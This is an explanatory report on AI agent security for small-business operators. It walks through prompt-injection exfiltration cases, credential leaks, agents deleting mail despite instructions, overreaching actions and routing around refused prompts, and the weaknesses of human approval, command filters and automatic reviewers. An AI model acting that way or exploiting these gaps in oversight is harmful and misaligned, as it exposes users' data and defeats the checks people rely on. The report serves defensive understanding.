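The loss at PocketOS involved no attacker. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated what an attacker could do to a user of the product. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the user connects a folder of confidential property files, adds a document from the internet and asks for an analysis. The agent follows instructions hidden in the document and, without requesting approval, uploads a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers to the attacker's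 account.

Cowork's sandbox blocked traffic to almost every internet address but allowed Anthropic's, because the product can't work without it. The attacker also had an Anthropic account, and the hidden text supplied a credential for it. The sandbox checked that the file was going to Anthropic but not whose account would receive it, so the user's file went to the attacker even though her own credentials stayed secret.

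PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, PromptArmor used the same flaw to extract customer records with Opus 4.5, which resists injection better than Haiku. Researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the flaw.

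Anthropic has since closed this route. Its *How we contain Claude across products* describes a filter inside the sandbox that passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the session's own token, so an attacker's credential no longer works there. More generally, InfoQ (2026) notes that approving an address grants access to every function reachable through it.

The fix was made when Cowork ran its code on the user's computer. Since 6 October, new tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's current safety page, the limits on network traffic don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors. An agent with a mailbox connector can therefore still send data out.

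Microsoft had a similar problem in May. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that Microsoft's agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from an outside website, and the requests for those images could carry data, including links that open files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, without a login. Such links are credentials too, though few people who email them think of them that way.

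Users sometimes introduce the harmful instruction themselves. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt included instructions, among ordinary setup steps, to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from the user's intent, but here the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing request. The exercise is also relevant to non-programmers, because people who aren't confident writing their own prompts are likely to copy other people's.

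### How often injections succeed

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, launched a public tracker that includes the chance of compromising a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* puts Claude models close behind Google's. Nemotron and Moonshot's Kimi line are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who chooses a model for a self-hosted assistant by price could end up with one that fails most of these tests.

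Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. In July, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. In the same comparison, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rates are more useful for a mailbox, because anyone who can email the firm once can email it 15 times.

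OpenAI reports a far lower number for the same model. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of attempts by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to find such weaknesses. The two numbers measure different things. OpenAI's counts single attempts and covers direct prompt injection, while Gray Swan's test plants the instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol had already been trained against the attacker used in this test.

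Gray Swan's tests are biased. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions against comparing models on a related test with 85 recorded agent sessions, because Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude and replaying a session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour.

How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with Auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls that a big deal. It is a large improvement, but Anthropic ran the test on its own model, and the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work. For Opus 4.6, released in February, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, 17.8% of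 first attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and was 57.1% with them.

Human attackers also succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts worked. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

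All these rates assume the agent is already reading an attack. Nobody knows how many messages in a small firm's mailbox contain one, so the owner can't use a test score to estimate her chance of trouble in a given week. The score can still help her decide which accounts to connect to the agent. A 2% rate may be tolerable for an agent that writes drafts and far too high for one that can pay suppliers.

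### Secrets that leak without an attacker

An agent can disclose a secret during ordinary work. When it reads a file containing a password, the password goes to the company that runs the model, may end up in a log, and can reappear in a message or document the agent writes. If the agent reads a planted instruction later in the session, that instruction could also get it to reveal the password.

The best evidence on how credentials leak concerns skills, packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent to teach it a particular job. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) identified 520 skills with 1,708 security issues between them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. A programmer checking that a login works may have the program print the token on the screen, which does little harm when only she can see it. But agent harnesses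 feed printed output to the model, so the model receives the token too.

Of the credentials that leaked, 89.6% could be misused immediately. Programmers had fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a secret was written into the skill itself, but copies that other people had already made still contained the secret. Reading the description before installing a skill would not have helped much, since the researchers found 76.3% of the cases only by examining the description and the code together. These numbers describe skills with known problems, so they don't show how likely any particular skill is to leak credentials.

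A newer report, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), describes a coding assistant that could not find its settings file. The assistant then read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and leaked working ones. The failure is plausible given Chen and Zhang's findings, but the report deserves less weight because it is tagged with the name of NordLayer, a security vendor, and one of its products. A vendor's anecdote also can't show how common the failure is.

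Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells the university's staff and students to keep passwords out of folders that the agent can use. Some passwords are easy to overlook, so before connecting a folder, the owner can search it for "password", "PIN" and "recovery code", and check any screenshots by eye.

### Narrowing what the agent holds

Giving the agent its own account is the most thorough change. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that an agent needs a separate account with the fewest possible permissions and its own activity log. The owner could create a login for the agent and share only one folder and one calendar with it. If something goes wrong, she can close that login without locking herself out, and the service's records will show which actions were the agent's. However, some services charge for a second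 user, and others allow only one login per account.

The next step is to narrow the credential's scope. Read-only access to an account prevents the agent from deleting or sending anything through it. The agent could still leak the account's contents if it can also browse the web or send mail from another account, so the owner has to consider all the session's connections together.

A short expiry limits how long a forgotten credential stays dangerous. Railway now lets customers connect an agent by signing in through a browser and picking the projects the agent may use. Railway then issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the disk, so an agent can't find an old one there months later. Expiry does little against an attack in progress, since an upload takes seconds.

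A vault or broker lets an agent use a secret without seeing it, so a hijacked agent can't reveal it. The vault stores the secret, and the broker is a program outside the sandbox that acts on the agent's requests. When the model produces a request such as "list the unread messages", the broker checks that the owner allows it, adds the credential, contacts the mail service and returns only the list. Anthropic designed Cowork in a similar way. The user's credentials stay in her computer's password store, and the session gets a token that has a narrower scope and can be revoked separately.

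An agent that works through a broker can still misuse its access, because a broker that sends email for the agent will also send the customer list if the rules permit it. Most non-developers will use a broker in the form of an OAuth connector, which keeps their password hidden from the agent. They lose that protection if they paste the password into the chat when a login fails.

All of this still leaves the owner needing to know how to cut the agent off. She can rehearse on a quiet day:

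1. Connect the account and ask the agent for something harmless, such as the subject line of the latest email.
2. Go to the mail service's own security page and remove the agent from the connected apps. Disconnecting it in the agent's settings may delete only the harness's copy of the token.
3. Start a new session and ask the same question. If the agent still answers from the mailbox, it has another way in, quite possibly a logged-in browser.
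4. Save the address of the security page somewhere other than the mailbox, and check that it opens on a phone.

After a real leak, she should also look for forwarding rules and connected apps she doesn't recognise. An intruder can leave these behind, and they may keep working after she changes the password.

### What an email login reaches

The table compares giving the agent the owner's own email login for the invoice task with giving it access to a separate billing mailbox, where it can read mail and write drafts.

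| What the agent can reach | Her own login | Billing mailbox, read and draft only |
|---|---|---|
| Old mail | Everything since she opened the account, including contracts, payslips and medical letters | Customers' billing messages |
| Sending | Anyone, in her name | Nobody, until she sends a draft herself |
| Deletion and forwarding | All her mail, and rules that copy future messages to another address | Nothing |
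| Other parts of the account | Often calendar, contacts and stored files | Nothing |
| Accounts elsewhere | Any service that sends password resets or login codes to her address | None, if she never uses the billing address to register |

People tend to forget that access to a mailbox can open other accounts through password resets. When someone enters her address on a shop's "forgot password" page, the shop emails a link that lets whoever opens it choose a new password. The link is a short-lived credential sent as ordinary text, so limiting the agent to read-only access to her main mailbox doesn't protect it. An agent that can read the email and open web pages can reset the password, and so can an attacker who gets the agent to pass the link on. A second login step on her phone blocks many such takeovers, but not every service offers one.

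She can find out which accounts her email address controls by searching her mail for "reset your password", "verify your email" and "welcome to", then checking her password manager for accounts that use the address as a username. The list may well include the firm's accounting package, website and tax-filing service.

She then sets up the billing mailbox, has customers' replies delivered there, and connects it through OAuth. She should read the approval page carefully, because some mail services treat drafting and sending as one permission. If hers does, the token can send mail even though she has blocked the agent's send tool, so she relies on the harness to enforce that block.

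The agent can still read customers' names, addresses and debts, and a planted instruction in a customer's reply can still reach it. A draft may contain the wrong amount or be addressed to the wrong person, so she has to check both before sending it. If the session also has web access, the agent could send customer data out without putting it in a draft. She can turn web access off for this task, since chasing six late payers doesn't require it.

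## Can people tell which of an agent's actions to stop?

With the billing mailbox, no reminder goes out until the owner presses "send" herself. Many agents rely on permission prompts instead, which protect her only if she refuses the right ones. She has to notice the one action that goes beyond the task (researchers call this overreach) among dozens that belong to it. In recent experiments, people did this badly, and knowing how to program did not seem to help much.

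### Seven actions nobody asked for

In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a paid research panel, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The 113 people in the final analysis supervised an AI assistant that took 18 actions over one simulated day. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for those goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

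Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Each of the three groups had a different way of deciding:

- The first group answered a permission prompt for every action.
- The second group worked with automatic review. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had checked each action against the task in advance. It let eight actions run and left ten to the participant.
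- The third group set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") before the day began for each of Yan's four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Prompt for every action | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
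| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, the share they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means they let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary work, so the other groups didn't block more simply by refusing everything.

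The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because writing them took about half a minute. Yan expects them to save more time over longer use, since people write the rules once and avoid prompts every day.

### Rules set to "ask"

The third group did badly because most of its rules only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Its 35 members wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories, which probably felt like the careful choice.

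These people faced 245 overreach actions, seven each. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133. The table shows how often each group approved each action when a prompt appeared.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Automatic review | Own rules, when set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
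| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

It's debatable whether the phone call belongs on the list. Nobody had asked for it, but nearly everyone approved it, and many people would thank an assistant for making it. Leaving it out lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before. Approval of the timesheet deletion is harder to explain away, because the assistant had no reason to touch the timesheet and the prompt stated that the deletion was permanent.

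The second group's results are perhaps the most discouraging. The automatic reviewer flagged ten actions for approval, including all seven that were overreach. Participants knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, but they still approved 46% of the overreach actions. If the reviewer had blocked all ten actions itself, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

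Some people also approved things they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about similar cases, such as whether the assistant should read their private messages to fill in details. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later prompts involved overreach to which the same person had answered "never", and people approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the particular case, but an operator who plans to refuse such requests later may end up approving them.

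It is less clear why people with their own rules approved more than the others. Part of the gap comes from who saw the prompts. Anyone with a "never" rule for private data, for example, wasn't asked about reading messages, so the people who were asked were probably more willing to agree. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the overall blocking rates count every action, including those the rules blocked. People may have relaxed because they had already set rules. The experiment didn't test this, and participants in all three groups reported feeling equally in control.

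### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint by a single author, and nobody's money or messages were at risk. People might look harder at a prompt that concerns their own bank account, but they might also look less carefully in their third month of using an agent than in an eleven-minute session they knew was research.

The groups were not fully random either. Yan first assigned people at random, then put later recruits into the standing-rules group because it was too small. Those recruits make up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 points against prompts for every action and 19.0 against automatic review, so they do not explain the result.

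The evidence for a difference between standing rules and automatic review is weaker. Running several statistical tests raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, so researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. After a strict correction across six tests, the difference between standing rules and automatic review was no longer statistically significant, but the difference between standing rules and prompts for every action still was.

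The rules were also crude. Someone who wanted the airport ride but not the lounge pass had only one spending rule to cover both, so "ask" was a sensible choice. But for private information, "never" would have had no downside, because both actions in that category were overreach. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, though they couldn't have known in advance what the assistant would try to read.

### One dangerous command

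The same month, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a larger experiment with a simpler design. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

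The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked 6 that automatic review had allowed, leaving 110 that neither blocked. The share the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published in the announcement making automatic review the default on most of its paid plans. That change lets its agents run longer without interruption. The announcement doesn't list the commands or describe the testers' programming skills. The testers also had little reason to protect someone else's practice project, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. They might well have caught more than 13.6% on their own computers.

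Anthropic also has some evidence from people working on their own projects. Its staff had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that a safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

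People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. A perfectly attentive reviewer would do the same if 97% of the prompts were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that people miss harmful ones. The experiment is better evidence because everyone in it received a command they should have refused.

The two experiments can't show whether non-developers or programmers are better reviewers, because their tasks were too different. Ordinary people blocked up to 60% of overreach, while testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. But Yan described a lounge pass in plain English, whereas the testers had to recognise a dangerous command among many routine ones.

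### What programmers look at

Other research covers professional programmers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Practitioners mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the agent's running commentary, but were less sure about things they couldn't see, such as how the agent chose its next step and where their data went. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 63% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, then watched the agent do something different from what they expected.

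Fewer than half of respondents (48%) said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. People could choose more than one answer, so these groups overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time. Carelessness is probably more common than these figures suggest, since people rarely like admitting it, and volunteers for a survey about permissions may care about the subject more than most.

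They gave practical reasons for approving. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another, facing a three-hour deadline, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Familiar requests also got less attention. One interviewee recalled that "after a while" the requests looked so similar that "I stopped caring". Some relaxed because the agent was working in a sandbox, and 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been on their own machines.

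Experience did seem to give them a better idea of which requests to check. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra system privileges, and 64% slowed down when a request was unexpected. Some 59% said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information, something the owner of the small firm did in the first version of her invoice task.

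An agent may try another route after a person refuses a prompt. One practitioner turned down several requests while fixing a fault with Codex. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Until they do, an operator who refuses a prompt should add the reason and watch what the agent tries next.

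The experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did expose technical experts and other people to the same kind of deception. Its 303 participants completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. For instance, a mail agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, and a travel agent inflated a competitor's price. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, 8.6% of those who had seen only a general warning at the start answered "yes" or "unsure".

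People with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed slightly less often than the others, at 6.8% against 9.6%. When a coding agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts reported anything odd. The difference between the groups is small enough to be chance, and the paper gives conflicting figures for the size of each group, so this doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at noticing. But the experts still rarely noticed. Li and colleagues suggest that they judged the quality of the agent's work without questioning how the agent had produced it.

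Programmers also see prompts that nobody could judge from the text alone. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. Approving it allows any code in the file to run. A programmer could read that code first, but only if she takes the time.

### How much is tiredness?

Approval fatigue is the tendency to agree more readily after answering many prompts. It suggests an awkward possibility, that asking people about more actions could make them less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. It contains 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and an imaginary reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous one is

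r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of prompts so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C set to 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts. Each further prompt then lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% after 65.

If the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lowered that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. The simulation also showed how an attacker might exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful action behind dozens of harmless requests.

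No people took part, and as Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The Claude Code experiment supports the general idea, since detection fell as prompts accumulated, but it contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. Fewer prompts might have kept them near that rate, but it would still have been poor.

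Fatigue explains even less of what happened in the simulated day. Nobody saw more than 18 prompts, and the group that saw all 18 blocked the most overreach. People in the standing-rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt, long enough to read a sentence and think about it. They seem to have read the request, found it reasonable and agreed. An operator who tries to pay more attention may therefore still approve too much.

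### What the prompt leaves out

A request can look reasonable because the prompt leaves out the information that shows it isn't. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example similar to the invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor, the file name is ordinary, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

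Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the prompt, with 20 people on each version. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
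| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, people who saw the last version could read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. They had to decide for themselves whether that broke their instructions. Most of the improvement came from having more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were so small that the difference from the full log could be chance. People also took twice as long to answer the better prompts, which they might not put up with dozens of times a day.

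Half the requests in this study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. In ordinary use, only one request in hundreds might be harmful, and people would probably catch a smaller share of them. Even the best version let about a quarter of the unsafe requests through. That version relied on software that tracked where each file's contents came from, which the owner's harness may not do. She can get part of the benefit by opening an attachment before she approves sending it.

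More information can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors in the usual lists of an agent's steps. The display they built to make errors easier to find raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong, possibly because its rows of green ticks looked reassuring.

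Checking the finished work has a similar weakness. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who ran tests and inspected an agent's output but still missed hidden defects, because none of their checks could have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. The owner would make the same mistake if she carefully proofread six reminders without checking who had already paid.

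### Plans and single actions

People do reject some requests. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and according to Anthropic, users reject 39% of those plans but only 3% of permission prompts for single actions. A plan comes while the operator is still thinking about what she wants, and it describes the work at a level she can judge. If she asked the agent to email customers whose invoices are late, and it proposes to "email every customer with an unpaid invoice", she can see at once that it has misunderstood "late".

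But people may reject a plan because they want a different layout or have thought of something to add. Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons, so we can't tell from the 39% whether people catch dangerous plans.

An earlier experiment suggests that people often let flawed plans through. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, including card payments and travel booking. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while it carried the plan out, and others could do both or neither. The researchers scored how well people's trust matched the quality of each plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the three tasks with good plans, but from 0.03 to 0.27 for the three with flawed plans. Most people trusted a plan that sounded plausible, whether or not it was right.

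Editing often made plans worse. On the tasks that began with a perfect plan, people's changes lowered the average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5. Editing helped in one task where the plan had combined two payments into one step and the agent missed one of them. No one who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did.

Stepping in while the agent worked clearly helped in one task, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick a trip that didn't match the request. About 5% of people succeeded when the agent ran by itself, and about 23% did when they could correct it. So approving a good plan did not make it safe to stop watching the agent. The agent in that study was older and weaker than current ones, which probably choose a matching trip more often, but people have not become better at reviewing plans.

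A plan also covers only the steps the agent predicts. The agent at PocketOS searched for a token after it hit an unexpected problem, and no plan written beforehand would have mentioned that search. The owner should still ask for a plan, because it is an easy way to catch a misunderstanding, but approving it doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do afterwards.

### Giving the prompt something to contradict

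These results favour making decisions before the agent starts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problem actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. A "never" rule also reduces how many problem actions people encounter, because the harness refuses any request the rule covers and the operator doesn't have to recognise it as bad.

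For the invoice task, "never" suits deletion and any folder or account the agent has no reason to open. Sending is harder because the owner has no simple rule that separates the six emails she wants from a seventh she doesn't. If she uses an agent that can send email, "ask" is the right setting for sending, as long as she sets up a way to answer the agent's requests.

Before the agent starts, she can use her bank statement to list the six late payers and what each one owes. When a prompt appears, she compares the name and amount with her list. A polite reminder to a customer who paid last week would look reasonable by itself, but that customer isn't on the list.

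## Which limits hold when nobody is watching?

Comparing each reminder with a list works only while the owner is at her desk. Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork* advertises scheduled tasks that run unattended, and she may well want the invoice task to run on the first of every month while she is out. Any limit she relies on then has to work without her, so it matters what enforces it. A written instruction depends on the model. Command filters and standing rules depend on the harness, automatic review depends on a second model, and a sandbox usually depends on the operating system. No enforcement is needed for anything the agent was never given access to.

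### An instruction that dropped out

In February 2026, Summer Yue connected her OpenClaw assistant to her real inbox and asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete. She had told it to confirm with her first, but it deleted email anyway. Krebs on Security reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

She said the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the assistant lost her instruction in the process.

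Compaction happens because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The user's request, every tool call and every result count towards the limit, and a few hundred emails can use it up. Many harnesses therefore have a model summarise the session so far, then continue from the summary. The summary might record that the user wants her inbox tidied but omit that she wanted to approve each deletion. From then on, the model works from text that doesn't include that condition, and the user may see no sign of the change.

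A model can also disregard an instruction that is still in its context. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include both this failure and instructions lost through compaction. Yue's weeks of testing could have revealed disregarded instructions but not lost ones, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Splitting a large job into several short sessions makes compaction less likely.

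Written instructions are still useful for rules that no permission setting can express, such as "late means thirty days after the invoice date", and models follow them most of the time. But a harness can enforce "ask me before deleting", and Yue had relied on the model to follow it.

### What a command filter can't see

A command filter, part of the harness, compares the text of each terminal command with a list. An allowlist names the commands that may run, and a denylist names those that may not. The filter applies its list throughout a long session, and it reliably stops a command that is always dangerous and always looks the same.

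A filter that checks only a command's text can't always tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two project folders in which a user asks the agent to clear out temporary files and rebuild the program. In both, the agent proposes the same command, which deletes whatever is listed in a file stored in the folder. In one folder that file lists only temporary material, but in the other it lists the source code and the version history. Because the command's text is identical, the filter can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, the owner can't tell which rows a spreadsheet macro called "Tidy" removes from its name alone.

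Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When every command could run, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With a checker that applied fixed rules and passed unclear cases to a language model, the figure was 69.6%.

Stricter checking didn't solve the problem. A model that read the whole conversation before approving each command reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked the necessary command in 61.8% of the safe twins because it couldn't tell them from their harmful counterparts.

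The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Wu and colleagues designed the tasks to hide damage, so none of these percentages measures how often an ordinary command does something unexpected. They do show that an approver needs to know what a command will do, and few people or filters know that.

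People also write loose filters. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written their own rule allowing terminal commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. People probably wrote them to get fewer permission prompts.

### A second model as reviewer

Automatic review compares an action with what the user asked for, which a filter can't do. Anthropic launched its version for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness first sorts the agent's tool calls. Calls that only read something run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project folder. Most others, including terminal commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the reviewer.

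The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. It doesn't see the results of tool calls either, so instructions planted in an email or web page don't reach it. But it also misses some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

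Review takes place in two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same material again in the second stage, this time reasoning through the case before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates for the two stages:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
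|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" is Anthropic's word for what this reference calls overreach. The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

The 17% is about nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from Anthropic's own staff, whose work has little in common with chasing invoices.

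In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer's request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared version history. Similarly, the reviewer might mistake the owner's instruction to "deal with the late payers" for permission to close their accounts.

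When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user. If the session has no screen for the prompt, the harness ends the session. Auto mode can therefore stop an unattended run, but only after several blocks.

### A harder test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 ambiguous requests for four kinds of technical housekeeping, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. For each request, they defined exactly which items the user was entitled to change, and placed beside them similar items that belonged to other people or served other purposes.

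The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, or 81.0%. In 51 cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project folder, so the reviewer never checked the action. The reviewer checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked.

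The overall benefit was small. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, and 29.7% with no checks at all.

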